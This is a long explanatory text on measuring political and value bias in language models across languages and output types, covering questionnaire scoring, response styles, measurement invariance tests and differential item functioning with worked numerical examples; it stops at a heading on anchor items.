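# Measuring political and value bias in language models consistently across languages and task types

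## What a political or value score of a language model is meant to show

A political or value score places a large language model, the type of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, on a scale of opinion or values, such as economic left to right. Researchers, developers and governments use these scores to compare models with each other, with political parties and with the public. Most scoring methods come from psychometrics, the branch of psychology that measures attitudes, abilities and personality.

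The vocabulary also comes from psychometrics. The construct is the attribute that a score should reflect, such as economic left-right position. An item is one question, statement or task, and an instrument is a fixed set of items with a scoring rule. The condition is the language, wording, answer format and type of task used to obtain an answer. The artifact type is the kind of output being scored, which can be a multiple-choice answer, an essay, a comment in a program or the program itself.

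Researchers differ on what a political or value score shows about a language model. Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Only a Little to the Left*, use political science's definition of ideology as a set of connected and stable ideas, and conclude that a model which argues for both sides has no political bias. Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026), in *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, treat a score only as the model's position on a given questionnaire in a given language, and infer no underlying preference from it. This interpretation is safer, but it gives no reason to expect the same result on another questionnaire or in another language.

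Suppose a model scores further left in Spanish than in English, and its essays on economic policy lean left while its code comments do not. Whether these results are facts about the model depends on how the scores came about.

### How a model gets a score

Levy Yeyati and colleagues gave five models the Political Compass Test, a popular online questionnaire of 62 statements. They sent each statement in a separate request with only the instructions, so earlier answers could not influence later ones. The model had to reply with a single digit from 0 (strongly disagree) to 3 (strongly agree). Language models draw their words at random from a probability distribution, and a setting called temperature controls how much the draws vary. At the temperature used, 0.5, a model could give different answers to the same statement, so the researchers ran the whole questionnaire four times in each language.

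A table of weights then converts each answer into points on an economic or a social axis. The researchers averaged the points for each item over the four runs, added them up within each axis and rescaled the sums:

economic score = (sum of points on 18 items) / 8 + 0.38

social score = (sum of points on 43 items) / 19.5 + 2.41

Both axes run from −10 to +10. Negative numbers mean left on the economic axis and libertarian on the social one. For example, an economic sum of −42 gives −42/8 + 0.38 = −4.87, which is Mistral Large's score in English. In Spanish it scored −6.59, which is further left.

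In the main experiment of *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) compute the average score directly from the model's probabilities for the four answers instead of sampling answers. Either way, averaging removes only random variation. If a Spanish statement has a different meaning from the English one, that difference is present in all four runs, and doing four hundred runs would make the average more precise without removing it.

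### The standard instruments

The Political Compass Test comes from a website that a political journalist set up around 2001. The site does not publish how it weights the answers, so Debevc and colleagues submitted 372 random answer sheets and worked out the weights from the scores. They found 18 economic items, 43 social items and one that affects neither score. Economic items have larger weights, so going from one extreme answer to the other moves the economic score by 1.11 points on average, compared with 0.47 for a social item.

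Faulborn and colleagues object that the test's makers documented little about how they developed and pretested the statements, and that some statements are loaded or irrelevant, such as one about astrology. The centre of the map is also hard to interpret. Debevc and colleagues point out that there is no reason to think (0, 0) is the average opinion of any public, and that random guessing also places a model there. A score near zero may therefore come from a moderate model or one that barely responds to the content of the statements.

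Voting advice applications are questionnaires on current policy that match voters to parties or candidates. The best known in Germany is the Wahl-O-Mat, which the Federal Agency for Civic Education (bpb) has run since 2002. The edition for the 2025 federal election had 38 statements, and the parties supplied their own answers and reasons (bpb, *Wahl-O-Mat zur Bundestagswahl 2025 geht online*, 2025). Users can agree with a statement, disagree, stay neutral or skip it (bpb, *Wie funktioniert der Wahl-O-Mat?*).

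The Swiss equivalent, Smartvote, has 75 questions with four possible answers from yes to no. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, coded the answers as 100, 75, 25 and 0 and compared 66 models with 184 elected members of the Swiss parliament. He found the main dimensions along which the politicians' answers differed, checked that the largest one matched the usual left-right order of the parties, and then placed the models on the same dimensions. This has the advantage over the Political Compass of comparing models with real politicians, but the scale is specific to one country and one election.

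Value surveys cover more than policy. The World Values Survey has interviewed national samples in almost 120 societies since 1981, using a standard questionnaire on topics including religion, democracy, family and gender equality. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel used it to draw a two-dimensional cultural map. The World Values Survey describes one dimension as the importance of religious doctrine in a society and the other as how far individuals plan their lives independently of kinship obligations.

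The psychologist Shalom Schwartz has a different scheme. *An Overview of the Schwartz Theory of Basic Values* arranges ten values in a circle that reflects which are compatible and which conflict. Schwartz provides four questionnaires in numerous languages in *A Repository of Schwartz Value Instruments*. GESIS, a German social science institute, lists the values covered by the 21-item version in the European Social Survey as achievement, benevolence, conformity, hedonism, power, security, self-direction, stimulation, tradition and universalism. Each item is a short portrait of a fictional person, and respondents indicate how much they resemble that person. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) puts such portraits to language models to compare their answers with those of Europeans from different countries and social groups.

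The Moral Foundations Questionnaire measures how much weight a person gives to concerns such as care, loyalty, authority and purity. Its second version, which psychologists developed with data from 25 populations, measures equality and proportionality separately.

In *GYROval*, Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) reviewed fourteen instruments that measure the values or cultural orientation of language models. Five put human questionnaires to models directly, five use newly written items, and four draw on existing test batteries, survey waves or item banks. Only three of the fourteen studies reported a statistic on whether the measurements were stable. Didenko and colleagues also note that the theories behind these instruments do not translate into each other. For example, a position on Schwartz's self-direction has no counterpart on the religious-secular dimension. Their own instrument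 describes situations with two acceptable courses of action, and the score is the share of choices that fall on one side.

When the model writes freely, someone or something has to turn the text into a number. Faulborn and colleagues let eleven models respond to 89 political statements, mostly in free text, and had a second program label each answer as agreeing, disagreeing, neutral or unrelated. For the left-wing statements they take the share of answers that agree and subtract the share that disagree, leaving out the unrelated ones. They do the same for the right-wing statements. The total is

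bias = (bias towards right-wing statements − bias towards left-wing statements) / 2

and runs from −1 (left) to +1 (right). A model that agrees with 70 percent of left-wing statements and disagrees with 20 percent has a left value of 0.5. If it agrees with 30 percent of right-wing statements and disagrees with 60 percent, its right value is −0.3, and the total is (−0.3 − 0.5)/2 = −0.4.

The labelling program, a general-purpose classifier, at first performed poorly on a test set that two of the researchers had labelled by hand, so they retrained it on 1,320 labelled answers. Its F1 score, a standard measure of accuracy, then reached 0.93 out of 1, but only on answers where its confidence was at least 0.9. They discarded the other third of the answers. Many newer evaluations instead use a judge model, a language model that scores another model's output.

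### Why two scores can differ

At least four causes could produce the results in the example, alone or together.

A model may really behave differently in different languages. Training data vary by language in volume, in how texts frame political questions and in institutional vocabulary, and developers may put more effort into supervising the model in some languages than in others. If Spanish speakers do get more left-wing answers, correcting the scores to remove the difference would hide a real finding that users and regulators have reason to know. The same applies to artifact types. A model might argue a case in an essay but keep politics out of its code, and a single average would not accurately describe its behavior in either. When such differences are real, the evaluator should publish the scores separately, and the developer can decide whether to retrain the model.

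Test items may not mean the same thing in different languages. "Liberal" suggests the left in American English but free markets in much of the Spanish-speaking world, so a literal translation can reverse an item's meaning. When Levy Yeyati and colleagues checked the official Spanish version of the Political Compass, they flagged ten of the 62 items for changes in meaning. They state that their main comparison cannot separate the model's behaviour from the effects of translation. The problem is worse across tasks. An essay on the minimum wage is about economic policy, but a comment in a payroll program may give the model no occasion to express a view on it, and a neutral score would then carry no information about the construct. These problems can be addressed by retranslating, replacing or dropping items, without changing the model.

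The model's response style, its tendency to answer in a certain way whatever the content, may have changed. The best-known response style in people is acquiescence, the tendency to agree. Researchers detect it with pairs of items that point in opposite directions. For example, on a five-point scale with a midpoint of 3, a model might answer 4 both to "the state should own the railways" and to "private firms should own the railways". *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (Meyer, Garcia and Wulff, 2026) estimates how far the model's position lies from the midpoint as half the difference between the two answers, here zero, and the response style as their average minus the midpoint, here one. A questionnaire with only the first statement would have recorded a left-wing position.

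Meyer and colleagues attribute 81 to 90 percent of the variation between 56 models on a personality questionnaire to such response styles, compared with 9 to 16 percent among people. The figures may differ for political items, but the risk is clearly larger with models than with human respondents. The Political Compass also carries this risk. Debevc and colleagues calculate that a model that always picks "strongly disagree", regardless of the statement, scores 0.0 on the economic axis and +4.36 on the social axis, which is well into authoritarian territory.

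Response style can also depend on the language. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, asked five models about legal texts and found that in English they leaned towards "no", in most cases even when "no" meant agreement. He found no clear pattern in German or Polish. If the same happens with political questions, this effect alone could make a model's scores differ between two languages.

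Sometimes a test's design makes a response style indistinguishable from an opinion. Barmettler also had models vote on 48 Swiss referendums, and Grok 4.20, from Elon Musk's company xAI, voted No on 91 percent of the progressive proposals and 94 percent of the conservative ones. He interprets this as aversion to change, but a habit of answering No would produce the same votes, because a No always keeps things as they are. Evaluators can deal with response styles by balancing the direction of the items and varying the order and labels of the answers, which requires asking the model again.

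The scorer may treat the outputs differently. If a classifier is less confident on Spanish text or short comments, a confidence rule like the one Faulborn and colleagues applied would discard more of those answers, and the remaining ones might not be typical. Length can also affect scores. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), judge models' ratings of how responsive a text was rose slightly with the number of words (a correlation of 0.13), and human ratings rose somewhat more (0.23). Those ratings were not about politics, but a similar effect could distort comparisons between essays and code comments, which are much shorter. Agreement with human raters would not rule out an error that the humans share.

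Even multiple-choice answers can be scored wrongly. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) describes a comparison between people and models in which 13 reverse-worded items had already been reverse-scored in the human data but not in the model data. This roughly doubled the apparent gap between people and models on those items, and correcting the error changed the ranking of the models. Scoring errors are the easiest to fix because the evaluator can rescore the stored outputs and check the scores against human labels in every language and for every artifact type.

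If a developer retrains a model to remove a Spanish lean that came from a mistranslated item, Spanish speakers may end up with answers that really differ from the English ones. An evaluator who rewrites items until both languages give the same score can hide a real difference. The cause of a score difference between languages matters less when the only question is which model scores higher than another and every model shifts by about the same amount. Didenko and colleagues found that the order of the models was stable across languages, topics and roles, even where scores moved by more than a fifth of the scale. But between four and five of the ten pairs of models that Levy Yeyati and colleagues compared switched order between English and another language.

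Psychometrics has two tools for this problem. Measurement invariance means that respondents at the same level of the construct give the same distribution of answers in every condition. For example, two equally left-wing models, one answering in English and the other in Spanish, should be equally likely to support a minimum wage. Average scores may still differ between the languages, because respondents' levels of the construct may differ. Differential item functioning (DIF) is a failure of invariance in a single item, where respondents at the same level answer differently in two conditions. A mistranslated statement is the typical case. Neither tool identifies the cause of a failure, and both can miss a tendency to agree that affects every item equally. This can happen if agreeing counts toward the same side on every item, because the tendency then changes the answers in the same way as a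 real change in position.

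## Testing whether a scale measures the same thing in two conditions

Meredith (1993), in *Measurement Invariance, Factor Analysis and Factorial Invariance*, expresses measurement invariance as an equation:

F(x | w, v) = F(x | w)

Here x stands for the answers, F for their probability distribution, v for the condition, and w for the latent trait, the unobserved quantity that a statistical model assumes underlies the answers. So at a given trait level, the distribution of answers is the same in every condition. Meredith was thinking of attributes of people, such as sex, age or ethnicity, but he calls the exact nature of v immaterial, so v can also be the language of a questionnaire.

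Nobody can observe the trait, so researchers cannot check this equation directly. They assume a simpler relationship between trait and answer, the factor model:

x = intercept + loading × trait + error

The intercept is the expected answer when the trait is zero. The loading is the change in the expected answer when the trait rises by one unit. The error covers everything else that affects the answer, including random variation and stable influences specific to that item. For example, suppose answers run from 1 to 5 and higher numbers are further right. If an item has an intercept of 3 and a loading of 1, a language model whose trait is −0.5 has an expected answer of 2.5.

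The trait has no natural zero or unit, so the analyst has to choose them, typically by setting the average trait in one condition to zero and one loading to 1. The analyst can then estimate how far the average in the other condition is from zero.

The usual method, multi-group confirmatory factor analysis, fits the factor model to every item in all conditions at once. It is "confirmatory" because the researcher specifies in advance which items depend on which trait. The inputs are the average answers and the covariances, which measure how strongly the answers vary together. Meredith insists on including the averages because covariances alone contain no information about intercepts. When items have only a few answer options, as in the Political Compass, researchers often replace the intercept with thresholds, the points on an underlying continuous scale at which a respondent switches from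 one option to the next.

### Four levels of invariance

Configural invariance requires the same pattern of factors in every condition. Meredith takes this to mean that the same loadings are zero in every condition and each of the others keeps its sign. If items on taxes and trade vary together in English, but in Spanish the tax items vary with items on obedience to authority, a Spanish "economic score" would describe something different from the English one. Configural invariance rules out such cases, but it does not justify comparing any numbers across conditions.

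Metric invariance also requires equal loadings. Suppose an item has an intercept of 3 in both languages but a loading of 1 in English and 0.2 in Spanish. A model with a trait of −0.5 has expected answers of 2.5 in English and 2.9 in Spanish. At a trait of −1.5 the expected answers are 1.5 and 2.7, so the gap between the languages grows from 0.4 to 1.2 as the model's position changes. With equal loadings, a one-unit difference in the trait produces the same difference in answers in either language. Researchers can then test whether two models are further apart in Spanish than in English, or whether economic position is related to another trait in the same way in both languages. They still cannot tell whether a model is further left in Spanish than in English.

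Loadings can differ even when the translation is perfect. Meredith describes a case where the items' response curves are steep in the middle and flat at the ends, and the groups come from different parts of the trait range. A straight line fitted to each group then has a different slope, and therefore a different loading, although the items work identically. This could easily happen with language models if most of them are near the left end of a scale in one language and near its middle in another.

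Scalar invariance, which Meredith calls strong factorial invariance, also requires equal intercepts. Any difference in average answers between conditions must then come from the trait, so researchers can compare average trait levels. In Meredith's own data, from 86 women and 71 men aged about 53, this did not hold for one of the twelve cognitive tests. The common factors did not account for a sex difference in general knowledge scores, so a man and a woman with the same abilities would have different expected scores on that test. Meredith attributes this to the men's higher level of education.

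Strict invariance also requires the errors to have the same variance. This matters when an evaluator applies a cut-off to individual scores. Suppose language models with a trait of −0.5 have an expected score of 2.5 in both languages, and the evaluator labels any model scoring below 2 as biased. If the error has a standard deviation of 0.25 in English and 0.5 in Spanish, about 2 percent of these models get the label in English and 16 percent in Spanish. Meredith considers strict invariance essential for practical uses of tests such as hiring, and Wu, Li and Zumbo consider it necessary for any comparison of constructs, but many survey researchers accept weaker forms of invariance.

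### How researchers decide whether a level holds

Each level keeps the restrictions of the one before and adds new ones, so the statistical models are nested. *A Review and Synthesis of the Measurement Invariance Literature* (Vandenberg and Lance, 2000) reviewed how researchers had tested invariance and proposed a sequence of tests. Researchers usually start with the configural model, add one set of restrictions at a time, and check whether the fit to the data gets much worse.

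The basic measure of misfit is chi-square (χ²), which grows with the distance between the averages and covariances in the data and those the statistical model implies. The degrees of freedom (df) are the number of observed averages, variances and covariances minus the number of estimated parameters. Four items in two languages give 8 averages and 20 variances and covariances. The configural model estimates 24 parameters, which leaves 4 degrees of freedom.

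Two other measures adjust for the size of the model or the sample. The comparative fit index (CFI) measures the improvement over a baseline model in which the items are unrelated, and 1 is a perfect fit. The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) measures misfit per degree of freedom, and 0 is a perfect fit. For G groups and N respondents in total, the formulas are

CFI = 1 − (χ² − df) / (baseline χ² − baseline df)

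RMSEA = √(G × (χ² − df) / (df × N))

The following results are invented for an example with 200 respondents in each language, four items and a baseline χ² of 1,012 with 12 degrees of freedom.

| Restrictions | χ² | df | CFI | RMSEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same pattern (configural) | 6 | 4 | 0.998 | 0.050 |
| Equal loadings (metric) | 9 | 7 | 0.998 | 0.038 |
| Equal loadings and intercepts (scalar) | 30 | 10 | 0.980 | 0.100 |
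| Scalar, except for one Spanish intercept | 12 | 9 | 0.997 | 0.041 |

Constraining the loadings to be equal hardly changes the fit. Constraining the intercepts to be equal as well raises χ² by 21 for 3 degrees of freedom, and chance alone would produce an increase above 7.8 only 5 percent of the time. The researcher would therefore reject scalar invariance. Letting one Spanish item's intercept differ removes most of the misfit.

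*Measurement Invariance* (Cheung, 2025) still teaches this comparison of χ² values, which is called the likelihood-ratio test. For example, a model fitted Meredith's data well until he required all sex differences to come through the common factors, which raised χ² from 143.27 with 129 degrees of freedom to 191.05 with 137.

χ² grows in proportion to the number of respondents, so the test rejects invariance over differences too small to matter when there are tens of thousands of respondents, and can miss large differences when there are forty. Researchers therefore also look at the change in CFI, and commonly reject a level of invariance if CFI falls by more than 0.01. Chen (2007), in *Sensitivity of goodness of fit indexes to lack of measurement invariance*, used two simulation studies to recommend cut-offs. She suggests a CFI drop of 0.01 combined with an RMSEA increase of 0.015 for samples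 above 300, and 0.005 and 0.010 for smaller samples. In the invented example, CFI falls by 0.018 and RMSEA rises by 0.062, so scalar invariance fails on both.

Meade, Johnson and Braddy (2008), in *Power and sensitivity of alternative fit indices in tests of measurement invariance*, simulated data that they knew were not invariant and found that a much stricter cut-off, a CFI change of 0.002, worked well. A scale whose CFI falls from 0.970 to 0.965 passes under the usual rule but fails under theirs. Chen also found that the same violation changes the fit indices less when the groups are unequal in size, so a comparison of 500 English respondents with 50 Spanish ones is more likely to pass than one with equal groups.

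The choice of index may affect published conclusions. Putnick and Bornstein (2016), in *Measurement Invariance Conventions and Reporting*, reviewed invariance tests in psychology and found that studies reporting indices such as CFI reached higher levels of invariance. These indices may be more lenient than χ², or researchers whose scales fail the χ² test may look for an index on which they pass. A report that a scale "passed" is hard to interpret unless it gives the index and the cut-off. For a political score, it is more useful to know how far apart the intercepts are, in points on the answer scale, and how much this changes the total.

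### When only some items fail

In another invented example, a scale has four items, each with a loading of 1 and an intercept of 3, and the average trait is −0.5 in both English and Spanish. One Spanish statement is worded more harshly than the English original, which lowers its intercept to 2.

The expected answer to every English item is 3 − 0.5 = 2.5, so the English scale mean is 2.5. In Spanish, three items have an expected answer of 2.5 and the fourth has 1.5, so the scale mean is 2.25. The models seem further left in Spanish, although their trait is the same in both languages.

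If the analyst assumes scalar invariance, the best-fitting factor model places the Spanish trait 0.25 lower. It then predicts 2.25 for every Spanish item, which is too low for three items and 0.75 too high for the fourth. The test detects this misfit. If the analyst frees the fourth intercept, estimating it separately for Spanish, the other three items give the same trait estimate, −0.5, in both languages.

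Under partial invariance, the analyst holds the loadings and intercepts of most items equal across the conditions, which connects the scales, and lets the ones that differ vary. Psychologists associate this approach with a 1989 paper by Byrne, Shavelson and Muthén. Putnick and Bornstein found partial invariance in about a third of the tests they reviewed. In the simulation study *Partial invariance in loadings and intercepts*, Bandalos (2008) found that unequal loadings did not harm later steps as long as the statistical model correctly specified which ones differed.

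Finding the right items is difficult. Analysts usually rely on the modification index, which estimates how much χ² would fall if they removed one restriction. They free the parameter with the largest index, refit the model and repeat until the fit is acceptable. Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2018), in *What to do when scalar invariance fails*, call this stepwise selection potentially questionable. One reason for doubt is the number of comparisons. An 18-item scale in English and five other languages has 90 intercepts to compare with English, and at a 5 percent significance level four or five of them would look different by chance. Tests designed for single items have the same problem.

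More data would not settle which items deviate. In the example, the Spanish trait could also be −1.5. Only the fourth item would then work properly, and the other three would have Spanish intercepts of 4. The expected answers would be exactly the same, 2.5 for those three items and 1.5 for the fourth. Analysts prefer the explanation with one deviating item because it is simpler and because a translator is usually more likely to get one statement wrong than three. But the answers cannot confirm this assumption about translators.

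The alignment method in *Multiple-Group Factor Analysis Alignment* (Asparouhov and Muthén, 2014) applies the same preference automatically. It starts from the configural model, in which every condition has its own loadings and intercepts. It then chooses the trait's mean and variance in each condition to minimise the total penalty on the remaining differences in loadings and intercepts between conditions. The penalty for each difference is roughly the square root of its size, which favours a few large differences over many small ones.

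In the example, if the trait is equal in both languages, one intercept differs by 1 and the loss is √1 = 1. If the Spanish trait is 0.25 lower, three intercepts differ by 0.25 and one by 0.75, so the loss is 3 × √0.25 + √0.75 = 2.37. If it is 1 lower, three intercepts differ by 1 and the loss is 3. The loss is lowest when the trait is equal, so the result of alignment is an equal trait and one deviating item.

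Alignment is most useful when there are many conditions. Asparouhov and Muthén point out that the scalar model then fits poorly and produces too many large modification indices to work through by hand. Marsh and colleagues call scalar invariance an "unachievable ideal" that researchers can only approximate. However, alignment re-expresses the configural estimates without changing their fit, so a good fit does not show that most items work the same way. If most of the Spanish items share an error, alignment treats the items without it as the exceptions.

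### Shifts that affect every item

Now suppose instead that all four Spanish intercepts are 0.25 lower, at 2.75, so the fourth item is no different from the others. The trait is still −0.5 in both languages. Every Spanish item has an expected answer of 2.25, so the scale means are 2.5 and 2.25, the same as before.

This time the test detects no problem. A Spanish trait of −0.75 with intercepts of 3 would give the same expected answer of 2.25 for every item and the same covariances, so no statistical analysis of these answers can distinguish a shift in all the intercepts from a real move to the left. Partial invariance does not help, because no item stands out. Alignment gives the real move as its solution, because that leaves no differences between intercepts.

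Four items provide four differences in average answers between English and Spanish. Estimating the difference in the trait uses up one of them, which leaves three to test whether the intercepts are equal. Constraining the four intercepts to be equal across the two languages therefore added only three degrees of freedom in the table above.

As a result, a problem can become harder to detect as it gets worse. The next table uses the earlier example with intercepts of 3 and lowers the intercepts of one to four Spanish items by one point. The last column shows the sum of squared errors that remains after adjusting the trait to fit as well as possible.

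| Spanish items affected | False gap in the scale mean | Remaining misfit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0 |

As more items are affected, the false gap grows steadily, while the misfit rises and then falls until it disappears. With three affected items, an analyst who looks for a single deviating item would free the intercept of the only unaffected one. Chen found a similar pattern in simulations. The change in fit did not grow steadily with the share of affected items when the violations all went in the same direction, but it did when the directions were mixed.

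A shift is undetectable only if it is proportional to the loadings. If two items have loadings of 1 and two have loadings of 0.5, a drop of 0.25 on all four doesn't exactly match any change in the trait. But the best-fitting change predicts the drop on each item to within 0.1 points, so only a large sample would reveal the difference.

Including items that point in opposite directions is a better safeguard. Suppose that agreement is right-wing on two items and left-wing on the other two, so that their loadings are 1, 1, −1 and −1, and that a tendency to agree in Spanish raises all four answers by 0.25. The test for equal intercepts can detect this tendency, because a move to the right would raise two answers and lower the other two. The tendency doesn't change the scale mean, because the increases cancel out when the evaluator reverses the scores of the left-wing items.

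Balanced items do not protect against every uniform shift. If a judge model rates all Spanish texts as slightly more left-wing than equivalent English ones, it lowers every Spanish score, whether the question is worded toward the left or the right. Meredith writes more generally that additive bias may be indistinguishable from natural group differences in the influences specific to each test. He describes invariance as an idealization that researchers can never finally establish in practice.

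Invariance tests therefore detect uneven shifts, but evaluators need evidence from outside the scores to detect uniform ones. The ten Spanish Political Compass items that Levy Yeyati and colleagues flagged for changes in meaning probably cause uneven shifts. To check for a biased judge, an evaluator could collect essays whose position is already clear, have bilingual reviewers confirm that the translations take the same position, and let the judge score both versions. If the judge scores the Spanish versions 0.25 lower on average, the same gap between the language models' own Spanish and English essays is not evidence of a political difference. For questionnaires, bilingual reviewers could rate how strong each statement sounds in each language without knowing which version is the original. Both checks take more work than another round of model fitting.

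### Languages, framings and artifact types in place of groups

Psychologists developed these methods to compare groups of people. For example, *Confirmatory Factor Analysis and Item Response Theory* (Reise, Widaman and Pugh, 1993) uses them to examine whether mood ratings from Minnesota and China are comparable. An evaluator of language models can compare conditions instead, treating the English answers as one group and the Spanish answers as another, and matching each translated statement with its original. The methods can also compare framings, such as a neutral question and one that mentions the user's politics, if the evaluator asks every question in each framing.

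Artifact types are harder to compare because an essay and a program have no items in common, so the evaluator has to create matching items. One way is to have every language model respond to a statement, write an essay and write a commented program about each of a set of policies, such as the minimum wage, rent control, rail ownership and inheritance tax. If the evaluator scores all the outputs on the same five-point scale, each policy serves as an item and each artifact type serves as a group.

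If code comments rarely express a view, their scores stay close to 3 whatever the language model's position, so their loadings are close to zero and metric invariance fails. If the loadings are equal but comments on rent control score further right than essays on it, scalar invariance fails for that policy. If all comments score further right by the same amount, the tests cannot distinguish a real difference in the model's behaviour from an effect of how the judge scores short texts.

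If the items in one condition have no counterparts in the other, there is nothing to hold equal. Rescaling does not solve this, because stretching an essay score from a range of −1 to +1 to the Political Compass range of −10 to +10 does not give the two scores the same zero or unit. An evaluator can still check whether language models that score further left on one also score further left on the other.

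The other big difference from most studies of people is that the same language models usually answer in every condition. Standard multi-group analysis assumes that the groups are independent, so it sets all covariances between answers in different groups to zero. That assumption is clearly wrong here, since a model that is further left than others in English is likely to be further left in Spanish too. A model may also have a view on one item that has little to do with its general position. For example, it may favour nuclear power more than its economic position would predict, and this would affect its answer in both languages.

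In *The Effect of Between Group Dependence on Measurement Equivalence/Invariance Tests*, Perdomo (2011) simulated what happens when researchers ignore dependence between the groups they compare. The likelihood-ratio test and the estimated loadings were practically unaffected, but tests based on changes in other fit indices performed worse, to varying degrees. The simulation covered only the loadings, so it does not show that comparisons of intercepts or average traits are equally safe.

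A better solution is to treat the data like a survey that interviews the same people twice. Vandenberg and Lance include such an analysis, and Wu and colleagues count the same respondents at different times as groups. For four items in two languages, the analyst puts all eight answers into one factor model, with one trait for English and one for Spanish. The two traits may correlate, and so may the errors of an item and its translation. The analyst then requires equal loadings across the languages, followed by equal intercepts.

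Using the same language models also makes the comparison more precise. If scores have the same standard deviation in both languages and a correlation of r, the standard error of the average difference across n models is

standard error = standard deviation × √(2 × (1 − r) / n)

With 50 models and a standard deviation of 1 in each condition, the standard error of the average gap between conditions is 0.20 if the two sets of scores are uncorrelated and 0.06 if their correlation is 0.9. An average gap of 0.25 would be hard to distinguish from chance in the first case and obvious in the second.

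Greater precision does not reveal the cause of the gap. A language model may really take different positions in different languages, so we cannot assume that its trait is constant and any difference is measurement error just because the same model answered twice. The uniform shift is therefore as ambiguous as it is with separate groups.

Pooling the conditions can also mislead researchers. When Meredith pooled the women and men in his data, he needed a fourth factor to get a good fit, and that factor was essentially uninterpretable to anyone who did not know it represented sex differences. Similarly, a factor analysis of pooled English and Spanish answers could produce a factor that reflects only the language, and a researcher might mistake it for a political dimension.

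Invariance in one comparison does not guarantee invariance in another. Meredith notes that a test can be invariant between the sexes but not between age groups within each sex. Similarly, a questionnaire that is invariant between English and Spanish may not be invariant when the framing changes, and Spanish essays may fail the test that the Spanish questionnaire passed. Five languages and three artifact types make 15 conditions. The alignment method can handle that many, but a few dozen language models are a small sample for estimating separate loadings and intercepts in each condition, and running the same models again does not add independent respondents.

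## Finding the individual questions that behave differently

An invariance test can show that a questionnaire works differently in English and Spanish. An evaluator who wants to repair the questionnaire also needs to know which questions cause the difference. Differential item functioning (DIF) analysis tests one item at a time to find them.

An item has DIF only if respondents with the same economic position answer it differently in English and Spanish. Suppose 60 percent of language models agree in English that the state should own the railways, and 75 percent agree in Spanish. If the models are also further left in Spanish on every other economic question, more of them should agree with this one, and the item works as intended. Psychometricians call such a difference in the trait itself "impact".

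Two groups of models can have very different average scores even if no individual item behaves differently between them. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, analysed HarmBench, a set of harmful requests that tests whether models refuse. Closed models averaged 0.776 and models with openly available weights averaged 0.507. But when the researchers compared models with a similar overall tendency to refuse, they found no item on which the two groups clearly differed.

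### Comparing matched respondents

The Mantel-Haenszel method sorts respondents into groups with similar total scores and compares the languages within each group. For a statement with two possible answers, it estimates a common odds ratio, α:

α = Σ (English agree × Spanish disagree / group size) / Σ (English disagree × Spanish agree / group size)

Both sums run over the matched groups. A value of 1 means that respondents with the same score are equally likely to agree in either language.

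In the following invented example, the statement is "Taxes on business should be lower". Each matched group has 40 respondents per language.

| Position on the questionnaire | Agree in English | Agree in Spanish | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 10 | 5 | 2.33 |
| Centre | 20 | 12 | 2.33 |
| Right | 30 | 22 | 2.45 |

The left group adds 10 × 35 / 80 = 4.375 to the upper sum and 30 × 5 / 80 = 1.875 to the lower one. The sums over all three groups are 18.125 and 7.625, so α is about 2.38. At the same political position, the odds of agreeing are more than twice as high in English as in Spanish.

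The Educational Testing Service (ETS), an American testing organisation, converts this ratio to its delta scale:

D = −2.35 × ln(α)

Here D is about −2.03, and the minus sign means less agreement in Spanish. In the usual classification, which Maeda and Lu (2025) give in *Finding Words Associated with DIF*, DIF is negligible if |D| is below 1, intermediate from 1 and large from 1.5. The example is in the large range, but the large class also requires |D| to be significantly greater than 1. The standard error is about 0.69, so D does not meet that requirement and the item is intermediate under a strict reading of the rules. Maeda and Lu write that DIF analysis needs at least hundreds of respondents per group, and the example has only 120 per language.

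The method can miss an item if the gap changes direction. If the Spanish numbers were 15, 20 and 25 instead, left-wing respondents would agree more often in Spanish and right-wing respondents less often, but α would be exactly 1.

Logistic regression can find this pattern. It predicts the probability P of agreeing from the total score, the language (0 for English, 1 for Spanish) and their product:

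ln(P / (1 − P)) = b₀ + b₁ × score + b₂ × language + b₃ × score × language

If b₃ is zero and b₂ is not, the item has uniform DIF, so the gap in log odds is the same at every score. If b₃ is not zero, the DIF is non-uniform and the gap depends on the score. In the original example, the log odds of agreeing are lower in Spanish by 0.85, 0.85 and 0.90, so the DIF is almost perfectly uniform. With the alternative numbers, the log odds in Spanish are 0.59 higher in the left group, equal in the centre and 0.59 lower in the right group. The statement therefore separates left from right less well in Spanish, which is the same problem as a lower loading in a factor model.

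Many political questionnaires have four or five answer options. For these, an analyst can take the difference in the average answer within each matched group, average the differences weighted by the number of Spanish respondents in each group, and divide by the standard deviation of the answers. Maeda and Lu call a significant result intermediate if it is at least 0.17 and large if it is at least 0.25.

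### Item response theory

Item response theory replaces the total score with an estimated latent trait, θ. In the one-parameter model, also called the Rasch model, the probability of agreeing with a statement is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

The parameter b is called difficulty because the theory comes from exams, where b is the ability level at which half the students at that level answer correctly. For a statement that the right supports, b is the position at which a respondent is equally likely to agree or disagree. If b is 0 in English and 0.85 in Spanish, a respondent with θ = 0 agrees with probability 0.50 in English and 0.30 in Spanish.

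The two-parameter model adds a discrimination parameter, a, which determines how sharply the item separates respondents on either side of b:

P = 1 / (1 + e^−a(θ − b))

A difference in b alone is uniform DIF, and a difference in a is non-uniform DIF.

For agree-disagree scales, the graded response model uses one threshold for each step between answers:

P(answer k or higher) = 1 / (1 + e^−a(θ − b_k))

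Suppose a statement has four options, a discrimination of 1 and thresholds at −2, 0 and 2. A respondent with θ = 0 chooses "strongly agree" 12 percent of the time. If the Spanish phrase for "strongly agree" sounds more emphatic, the last threshold might be 3 in Spanish, with the other two unchanged. The same respondent would then choose "strongly agree" only 5 percent of the time. Grouping the answers into "agree" and "disagree" would hide this difference, because the respondent would agree half the time in both languages.

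*Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* (Wachter, Radloff and colleagues, 2025) used a related model for political statements. The model lets the distance between "agree" and "strongly agree" vary from one statement to another.

### Anchor items

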